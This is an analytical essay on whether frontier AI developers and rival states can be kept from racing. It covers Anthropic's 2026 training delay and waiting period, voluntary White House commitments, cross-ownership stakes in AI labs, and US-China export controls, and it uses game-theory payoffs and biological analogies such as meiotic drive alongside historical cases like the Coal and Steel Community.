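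Some details of Amodei's proposals count against the charge. The rules he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would be exempt. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect developers from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports both positions. A company that only wanted shelter from competition and lawsuits would have little reason to take them. But even a sincere proposal can help the company that makes it, which is a good reason for someone other than the developers to write the rules.

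### The White House accord

President Trump dismissed fears of AI as "a hoax" on 14 September. On 29 September he signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive had opposed Amodei's call.

The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It contains four commitments but no dates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

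The companies had promised to watch their models more closely, which they could do without slowing development. This also made the accord much safer under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, since hiring an auditor does not reduce output.

### Anthropic delays a model

Five weeks after the accord, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. This comparison covers a whole year, so we cannot use it to judge whether Amodei's September essay had changed anything, but it does indicate how much acceleration a slowdown would have to offset.

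Amodei announced more concrete steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that pretraining would move from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

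Anthropic also promised a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work. Parekh lists several further steps:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse;
- it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others;
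- it restricted access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models.

Anthropic calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, but they are still the best evidence that a call to slow down changed what a developer did. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Others thought the measures did far too little. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. A 14-day wait for each would total only 84 days.

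Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of slowing down. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improved AI model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

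These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but it makes sense that the last one is small, because Anthropic's researchers can keep making discoveries while the training run is delayed. Amodei may still be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic, since a company can lose its lead in six weeks even if the industry hardly slows. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests investors were not alarmed, although other news may have contributed.

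Anthropic took all of these steps on its own. Amodei hopes rivals will copy them, a process he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Imitation carries much less antitrust risk than a pact. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must remain a leading developer to have this influence, which encourages the others to race harder.

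### Auditors by December, and proposals for limits

On 3 December, the White House published dates that the six companies that had signed its accord had agreed with a government task force, which includes Ferguson as a vice chair. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

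The table lists the main promises from June to December. None of them carries a penalty.

| Who promised, and when | Promise | Deadline | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Expects to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do so | None | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic, September | Give embedded evaluators ongoing access | Immediate, and begun by November | The evaluators |
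| OpenAI, September | Give independent evaluators similar access | None given | The evaluators |
| Anthropic, November | Postpone pretraining of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic decides whether to extend the delay |
| Anthropic, November | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Applies after each such model | Possibly the embedded evaluators |
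| Six companies, December | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The public can see most of this |
| Six companies, December | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The auditor and a board committee |
| Six companies, December | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | The company's board |

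The proposals for legislation are stricter. Amodei's November outline would require a risk assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases and internal training. A qualified agency could lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait. Developers whose models reached certain capability thresholds would have to stop until their safety and security had improved to match.

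Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that thresholds are the best way to set the pace, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgements. He would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research. He would also pause that research as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

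Another proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the leading developers accept independent audits. OpenAI supports it. Senators from both parties were also working on a plan that would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune said it would be hard to pass anything soon.

### A shared threat, but no shared stake

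Like ant queens that start a nest together, the companies faced a shared threat. None of these sources makes this comparison, but it shows why a shared threat may not be enough to make them cooperate. A queen who joins others gets more workers to defend her own nest, whereas a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage alone while reducing the danger for everyone, including the rivals that keep going.

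A conditional promise to hold back depends on catching cheating in time, but verification had only begun. Evaluators embedded at every leading developer could catch it if they shared their findings with the other developers. The auditors due by 31 December work for each company separately, and the published commitments don't require a developer to stop when a rival's audit goes badly.

A company that broke its word would lose only its reputation. Amodei's proposed law would change this by letting the government block a release or a training run, and it would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. Each developer would still want its rivals to fall behind, though. If Anthropic's six-week delay allows OpenAI to overtake it, Anthropic has no claim on what OpenAI gains.

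## Could shared ownership or a joint project tie rivals' fortunes together?

If Anthropic owned part of OpenAI, it would share in OpenAI's gains. In an egalitarian transition, shared reproduction gives partners a similar stake in each other's success, because neither can multiply unless the other does. The same is true of the genes in an animal's body, which come from unrelated ancestors but can reach the next generation only through that body's eggs or sperm.

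### Fair meiosis and the genes that break it

Animals and plants carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. In meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, each egg or sperm receives only one of the two, and each copy normally has an even chance of being included. A copy that can't improve its odds against its partner can gain only if the whole body leaves more offspring, which *Ancient gene drives* gives as the reason genes cooperate. An even chance also helps natural selection favour the best versions of a gene, because each version gets a fair test, according to *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*.

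Genes that break this rule are called meiotic drivers. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes drivers on the X chromosome of fruit flies that kill sperm that don't carry them, and one in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* that gets into more than its share of working reproductive cells. In yeast, drivers called *wtf* genes produce a poison and its antidote. Reproductive cells that don't inherit the gene die, so drivers of this type can be passed to up to 100 per cent of offspring, as *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* explains.

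Suppose an ordinary parent has 100 offspring, so each gene copy reaches 50 of them on average. A driver reduces the parent's offspring to 60 but gets into all 60. The driver gains 10 copies, while a typical gene on another chromosome falls from 50 copies to 30. In general, a rare driver that reaches a fraction *k* of the offspring and costs the parent a fraction *c* of them will spread if

2*k*(1 − *c*) > 1

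A driver that reaches every offspring can therefore spread even if it destroys nearly half of its carrier's fertility.

Most other genes, which biologists sometimes call the "parliament of genes", lose from this, so selection favours any of them that can suppress the driver. Veller (2022) points out in *Mendel's First Law* that selection can also favour suppressors near the driver on the chromosome, and that these spread faster in his model. Drivers can then evolve ways round the suppressors. Suppressors and ways round them have both evolved in the case of Segregation Distorter, a sperm-killing driver in fruit flies that *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* examines. Some drivers may have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so even this very old form of shared reproduction needs continual enforcement.

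None of these biologists discusses companies. By analogy, two laboratories could agree to split their profits evenly, and one could then cheat by moving its best model into a business it owned outright. When a gene cheats, thousands of other genes in the body lose, but here the only loser would be the other laboratory. The partners would therefore need an outside auditor or a court.

### How large a stake would be enough?

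Suppose two groups each own a laboratory, and each trades a share *s* of its own laboratory for the same share of the other while keeping control of its own. As in the earlier racing game, each laboratory gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

- If the rival holds back, racing brings 5(1 − *s*) and holding back brings 3(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, which is 3. Holding back is better when *s* is above 40 per cent.
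- If the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 5*s*. Holding back is better when *s* is above 20 per cent.

| Share of the rival (*s*) | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 3 | 1 / 0 | Both race |
| 10% | 4.5 / 3 | 1 / 0.5 | Both race |
| 30% | 3.5 / 3 | 1 / 1.5 | One races and the other holds back |
| 50% | 2.5 / 3 | 1 / 2.5 | Both hold back |

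A 50 per cent swap is the closest equivalent of fair meiosis, because each group of owners gains equally from either laboratory's success. The 30 per cent swap is less reassuring because each laboratory does best by doing the opposite of its rival, and both would prefer to be the one that races.

The thresholds would rise to about 67 and 25 per cent if the companies themselves held the shares, because part of each company's stake in its rival would then be a stake in itself. These higher thresholds also apply to a company that owns part of its rival but still belongs entirely to its own shareholders.

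The calculation also assumes that the laboratories are equally valuable, that there is no third competitor, and that managers care about the total value of their owners' shares. A chief executive who wants to be first, or who trusts nobody else to build AI safely, might race whatever the size of the stake. Owners could also sell their shares, quickly if the company is listed, whereas a gene cannot leave its body for a more promising one.

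The most important assumption is that racing lowers the two laboratories' combined payoff, which is 6 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Shared ownership makes them behave more like one company, but one company may still be reckless. If racing raised their joint profits and endangered only other people, owners with equal stakes in both would want both to race.

### Investors who own several rivals

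Rivals can also be linked without owning each other if the same investors own shares in both, which economists call common ownership. Large investment funds hold shares in most listed American companies, so the question applies well beyond AI.

In 2000, Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out a way to measure the effect. Suppose managers weigh each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's votes. The weight they give to a dollar of the rival's profit, relative to a dollar of their own, is then

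sum of (votes × stake in the rival) ÷ sum of (votes × stake in their own company)

added up over all shareholders. As an example, a fund has 10 per cent of the shares and votes in two laboratories, and a founder has 20 per cent of one of them. The other shareholders are too small to matter. In the founder's laboratory the weight is (10 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10 + 20 × 20) = 0.2. This plays the same role as relatedness in the racing game, where the thresholds were 1/4 and 2/3, so the founder's laboratory would still race.

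Without the founder, the formula gives a weight of nearly 1, as if a fund with a tenth of the votes made every decision. That is hard to believe for funds that rarely tell managers how to compete. If the fund's shares carry no votes, the weight is 0.

The evidence is disputed. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership had made American airline tickets about 3 to 7 per cent more expensive on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and found no effect from ownership itself. They attributed the correlation to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also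 weighing their rivals' profits.

Common ownership might weaken competition even if investors give no instructions. Miguel Antón and colleagues reported in 2023 that in industries with more common ownership, managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance, which would give them less reason to compete hard. But even if the airline estimate is right, the effect on ticket prices is only a few per cent. A laboratory that held back a frontier model would give up far more than that.

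### Who owns the developers?

Large technology companies now own substantial parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The rest are estimates by the commentator M. G. Siegler, from November for Anthropic, in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* (Siegler, 2026), and from March for OpenAI, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026).

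| Investor | Share of Anthropic | Share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | About 6%, if it invests all it has promised |
| Google | 13.4% | None reported |
| Nvidia | About 2.5–3.5% | About 4% |
| Microsoft | About 1.5% | About 23% |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns roughly 5 per cent of SpaceX (Mullick, *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*, 2026). This gives Google a stake in a second competitor, xAI. Alphabet paid $900 million for its shares in 2015, and they were worth about $94 billion at the end of June 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion*, 2026).

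If the racing game applied to Google and Anthropic, Google's 13.4 per cent stake in Anthropic would be too small to change its choice. If Anthropic raced, Google would get 1.13 by racing and 0.67 by holding back. If Anthropic held back, Google would get 5 by racing and 3.40 by holding back.

Amazon can convert its notes into Anthropic shares only while its stake is no more than 12 per cent, and Lichtenberg reports that it chose not to waive that limit. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent, closer to the threshold. A contract limits Google's stake to 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies have therefore agreed to stay below the level at which their shares in Anthropic might begin to restrain them.

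The ownership stakes do not appear to be mutual, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to own a significant part of the other or of any company in the table. Even if Google's stake in Anthropic were large enough to make Google hold back, Anthropic would have no matching reason to do so and would do best by racing ahead.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The seven co-founders together own about 12.8 per cent of the company, less than either investor, but they control it through a special class of share. Amazon and Google therefore have zero weight in the common-ownership formula.

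Investors do have financial influence over developers, but it discourages them from delaying a model. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which a developer might miss if it delayed a model. The cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces, and those sales produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

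Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft own parts of both leading developers, so they come closest to the common owners that economists study. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round in which Nvidia promised $30 billion and Amazon also took part. But common owners have a reason to restrain a race only if it costs them money, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia had $115.8 billion of revenue and only $1.8 billion of net gains on its shareholdings (Osmonbekov, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, 2026). A slowdown that reduced chip sales would probably cost Nvidia much more than it could gain on its shares if the developers competed less.

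Siegler calls these investments hedges, which seems right. They make losing to Anthropic less painful for Google, but stakes of this size give Google little reason to stop trying to win.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any like-minded, safety-conscious project that seemed likely to succeed within two years. Keeping that promise would tie two rivals' fortunes together without either buying shares in the other. The charter doesn't say who judges whether a rival meets these conditions, so the decision presumably belongs to OpenAI's board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the promise among the commitments that survived the company's 2025 restructuring, which left a non-profit foundation in control. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, nine of the foundation's 11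 directors also sit on the company's board, and they would have to tell its investors that it was going to stop competing.

OpenAI has not announced using the clause, although by 2026 the conditions no longer looked far-fetched. Musk had conceded that Anthropic was ahead, and Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety. But OpenAI can always argue that Anthropic's values differ from its own, that the lead is too small, or that nobody can put a probability on success within two years. The charter also leaves the terms of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival can't know in advance what it would receive. And the promise commits only OpenAI unless the other laboratory makes a similar one.

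In the racing game, both laboratories could gain from a bargain in which one stops racing and receives a share of the other's payoff. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5, so any share between 20 and 80 per cent leaves both with more than 1.

The two companies could still fail to agree, because each may expect to win. Antitrust law would be another obstacle, since one company would be paying its main competitor to leave the market. Customers would lose the choice between the two, and the surviving project would face less competition just as its technology became most powerful. Strengthening the leading developer is also in tension with the charter's own promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

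### The windfall clause

A company that signed a windfall clause would promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. In their main example, the promise takes effect when a company's annual profit reaches a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1 per cent, which would be more than $1 trillion in 2026. Accountants could determine whether a company had reached that level, so this trigger is much clearer than the one in OpenAI's charter. It is harder to settle who should decide how to spend the money.

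O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to find the promise cheap because profits on that scale were so unlikely. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause, and none has come near the trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in 2026 was about $150 billion a year, before costs. The promise becomes more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely, so the best time to ask for it may be passing.

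OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which limited how much its early investors could earn and reserved the rest for its non-profit parent. It removed those limits in its 2025 restructuring. The non-profit instead received 26 per cent of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman and adds a clause under which the winner donates part of its winnings. Teams in the earlier model can sacrifice safety for speed, and how much they sacrifice depends partly on "enmity", meaning how much worse a team thinks it is to lose to a rival than to win. In the paper's model, the smaller prize does not by itself change how teams behave. The clause makes them more careful only by reducing enmity, because the loser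 also cares about what the winner's donations achieve.

The racing game gives a similar result. If both laboratories promise half their earnings to medical research but neither cares about it, all the payoffs fall by half, to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and both still race. If each instead values every donated dollar, including its rival's, as much as a dollar it keeps, racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 and holding back is worth 4.5, so it would still race against that rival. For both to hold back whatever the other did, each would have to pledge more than two-thirds of its earnings.

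A windfall clause might still be worth having, since it would spread the benefits of AI to people who own no shares in AI companies. But it does little to restrain racing unless the pledge is very large and the companies agree where the money should go.

### One laboratory instead of several

A joint laboratory would tie rivals together most closely, because its members would no longer have separate projects to race with. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a joint laboratory for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments fund together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would build the most advanced AI, and governments would ban everyone else from doing so.

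If companies can keep their own projects, a CERN for AI adds one more laboratory to the race and does not change their incentives. A consortium with a legal monopoly would end the race, and its member governments would decide what it built and when it stopped.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. Governments founded this satellite consortium in 1964, and its members later held shares roughly in proportion to how much they used the system. The United States began with about 61 per cent, which helps explain why it joined. A similar scheme for AI could give developers shares in return for their staff, models and chips, so that all of them would gain from its success.

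All these plans start with a political agreement, which governments have not made. The leading developers have little reason to ask for one. The one in front would give up a good chance of winning outright for a share of a joint project, while those behind would gain most from joining. A fair division becomes easier to agree on as their chances become more equal, but the leader can rarely be sure of staying in front, which is the best argument for joining early.

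If rivals combined into a single laboratory, customers would lose the competition that now lowers prices and improves models. Researchers would lose a check on mistakes, because rival laboratories try different methods and can find flaws in each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. If the single laboratory made a serious error, no competitor would have a better approach ready. Its control of the world's best AI would also give great power to whoever ran it, and thieves and hostile governments would have only one target.

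A member might also break away. Suppose two companies merge their projects and split the 6 points from holding back, so each gets 3. One of them then races in secret and scores 5 while the joint laboratory scores nothing. If the joint laboratory can recover a fraction *f* of that gain and divide it equally between the two companies, the breakaway company keeps 5 − 2.5*f*. That is less than the 3 it would get by staying only if *f* is above 80 per cent. To recover that much, the joint laboratory would have to detect the secret project and then take the gain back from a company that might by then have the most capable AI in the world.

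## Is either route open to rival states?

A joint AI laboratory would need the consent of governments, above all those of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. No court can force either government to keep an agreement, as a court can with companies. For either biological route to help, something other than kinship or shared reproduction must align the two states' interests. The comparison between rival states and merging organisms is again an analogy, and none of the sources below makes it.

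### Allies as relatives

A defence alliance gives each member a stake in the others. NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The European Union's members share laws, a court and a budget. But the United States and China belong to different blocs, so they don't have these ties to each other.

A shared ideology is a weaker tie between states than an alliance. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, yet their troops fought on the border in 1969, partly because each government claimed to lead the same movement. Male fig wasps fight their brothers for a similar reason, since they compete for the same females. Democracies have very rarely gone to war with one another, but that does not apply to rivalry with China, which is not a democracy.

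Kinship within blocs can even worsen rivalry between them. Suppose half the world's states have one political system and half have another, so two states chosen at random share a system half the time. The formula used earlier for companies' safety policies then gives a relatedness of (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1 within a bloc and (0 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = −1 between blocs. Negative relatedness can in theory favour spite, in which an organism lowers its own fitness to harm another.

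States can have different systems without wanting each other to fail. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. In the racing game, if its rival holds back, a state that subtracts half its rival's score from its own gets 5 by racing and only 1.5, instead of 3, by also holding back.

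Allies do not always agree about AI either. France and Canada signed the Paris Call, but the United States did not.

### Chips for minerals

The egalitarian route looks more promising at first, because the American and Chinese economies have different strengths. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the machines and factories needed to make them. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of these 17 metals go into the powerful magnets used in electric cars, missiles, disk drives and chipmaking machines.

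Both governments restrict these exports. The table shows the main measures in early December 2026.

| Government | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licences for advanced AI chips sold to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries | In force |
| United States | Licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with new limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
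| China | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force since April 2025 |
| China | Controls on five more rare earths, on some processing technology and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Controls on sales of another group of minerals to the United States | Suspended, probably until 27 January 2027 |

American rules on chip sales have grown by closing one gap after another. On 31 May 2026, officials confirmed that a company needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap.

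A Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The November rule is meant to stop this. The commerce secretary judged the five named countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Thailand is an American treaty ally, so membership in the bloc did not exempt it. Reports differ on which data centres the rule covers.

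China introduced its broadest controls in October 2025, applying them to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same method for semiconductors. China suspended the controls for a year after trade talks with Washington, and on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension lapsed, extended it by two months. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives two end dates for the separate suspension announced on 24 November, "through 2027" and 27 January. The January date is more likely because it would also be a two-month extension.

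The truce has not stopped smaller restrictions. In June 2026, China put 10 American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026).

American controls directly limit AI development, because a developer with fewer chips can train and run fewer models, while Chinese controls affect manufacturing as a whole. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warns that the return of the Chinese controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. China can therefore threaten major economic damage, but it would take longer to slow an American AI laboratory.

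### When dependence becomes a weapon

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how a state can turn such links to its advantage. Economic networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what its adversaries do (the "panopticon effect") and cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

A state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. The United States and its allies could monitor and block banks through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data but had no legal means to make companies cut off other countries. The oil market has too many sellers for monitoring or blocking to work well.

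Farrell and Newman argued that networks often make one side far more vulnerable than the other, and that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave. They were responding to scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that interdependence usually makes both sides vulnerable and so discourages coercion.

Suppose, for example, that a country saves $10 billion a year by importing a material instead of producing it, but would lose $100 billion in any year when the supplier cut it off. Importing pays as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 10 per cent, which is the saving divided by the loss. If the supplier cuts off the country once and the country now puts the yearly chance at 20 per cent, it does better to produce the material itself, even if the supplier never cuts it off again.

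Bacteria that rely on their neighbours for an amino acid face the same trade-off, but a government can prepare for a shortage. Farrell and Newman give the example of China, which seems to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The United States is also trying to reduce its own dependence on China. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer.

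The truce is some evidence for Keohane and Nye's view, since each government could badly hurt the other and each suspended some of its measures. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that both governments formalised the extension before Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet. But *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, interprets Xi's approach in May as an attempt to buy time. If both sides are using the truce to become less dependent on each other, it resembles the peace between founding ant queens, which lasts until each can manage alone.

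Trade in chips and minerals also gives rival states nothing like the shared reproduction that made mitochondria safe partners for their host cells. American officials restrict chip exports to China because they expect the United States to gain if Chinese AI develops more slowly.

### Coal and steel in 1951

Rival states have sometimes tied vital industries together on purpose. France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed in May 1950 to put their coal and steel under a common authority. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had drafted the plan. Armies depended on coal and steel, so a country that did not control its own supply would struggle to prepare for war. Schuman said the plan would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

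France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, for a term of 50 years. The governments gave up most of their power to favour their own producers through measures such as tariffs, quotas, subsidies and discriminatory prices on coal and steel traded among the six. Companies kept ownership of their mines and mills. The common market opened in 1953.

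A High Authority of nine people ran the scheme. No more than two members could come from one country, and none could take instructions from any government. The Authority could demand information from companies and fine those that broke the rules. In a serious crisis, it could also set production quotas if the council of national ministers agreed. An assembly could dismiss the High Authority, and a court settled disputes.

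**The members shared the gains.** France got coal from Germany's Ruhr region on the same terms as German buyers. West Germany got equal status and the end of special Allied controls on the Ruhr. The High Authority raised a levy on coal and steel production and used part of it to help workers who lost their jobs. For a few years, German and Dutch coal producers also paid to support less efficient Belgian mines.

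The Community probably worked by making each country's heavy industry visible to the others and harder for governments to use against their neighbours. It can't have worked mainly by giving its members a share of one another's profits, because the levy could not exceed 1 per cent of the value of production without the ministers' approval. That is far below the 20 per cent stake needed to change either side's choice in the racing game.

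It is hard to say how much the European Coal and Steel Community contributed to peace. France and Germany have not fought since, but both also joined NATO and feared the Soviet Union. The Community's High Authority was weaker in practice than on paper. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, it asked the members' ministers to declare a crisis so that it could limit production, and they refused. A plan to pool the members' armies failed in the French parliament in 1954, even though France had already accepted joint rules for steel. AI is a source of military power as well as an industry, so states may resist joint rules for it too.

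Several conditions that helped in 1951 are missing between the United States and China.

| Western Europe in 1951 | United States and China in 2026 |
|---|---|
| American forces protected the members from a common threat | No stronger state protects both |
| West Germany was still under Allied supervision and gained freedom by joining | Each would give up freedom it already has |
| France needed German coal for its steelworks | Each needs the other's exports but is trying to need them less |
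| Inspectors could measure coal and steel in tonnes | Inspectors could count chips, but would find it harder to tell what the chips were training |

American protection was probably the most important. It made a German revival less frightening for France, and American officials pressed to break up the Ruhr's powerful coal and steel groups while the six were negotiating. This was scaffolding in Rainey's sense, because outside support held the partners together. No outside power could now play that role, because the United States is one of the rivals.

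The closest modern equivalent might pool chips instead of laboratories. A common authority could count and inspect the large chip clusters in both countries and license new ones, while companies kept their models. It would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply much of the equipment. The United States would also have to stop using its lead in chips as a weapon, the opposite of its policy in November 2026.

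### The Baruch Plan

The United States had made a more ambitious offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed that a UN authority should control dangerous atomic activities everywhere, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto, and would not accept inspections that might leave it permanently behind. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

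In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons. He compares the two on eight dimensions and finds AI worse because its civilian and military uses are inseparable, rivals cannot verify each other's restraint, and new developers can enter easily. He cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

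The first point is persuasive, but entry is not easy at the frontier, where a developer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. The drone war is also weak evidence about peacetime rivals, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

### What the governments wanted in late 2026

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". "Globalist" would leave room for strict American rules, but either version rules out strong international ones. Trump's officials had already told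 the UN in 2025 that they rejected global governance of AI.

His government had announced the new chip rule three days earlier, so it was willing to restrict a rival's AI, but it would not accept international limits on its own.

Xi, by contrast, called at the same meeting for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries and offered $20 million for regional cooperation (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

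China has proposed institutions too. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, suggested a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. These efforts may spread useful safety practices, but they also strengthen China's bloc, and countries can join them without either superpower slowing its AI development.

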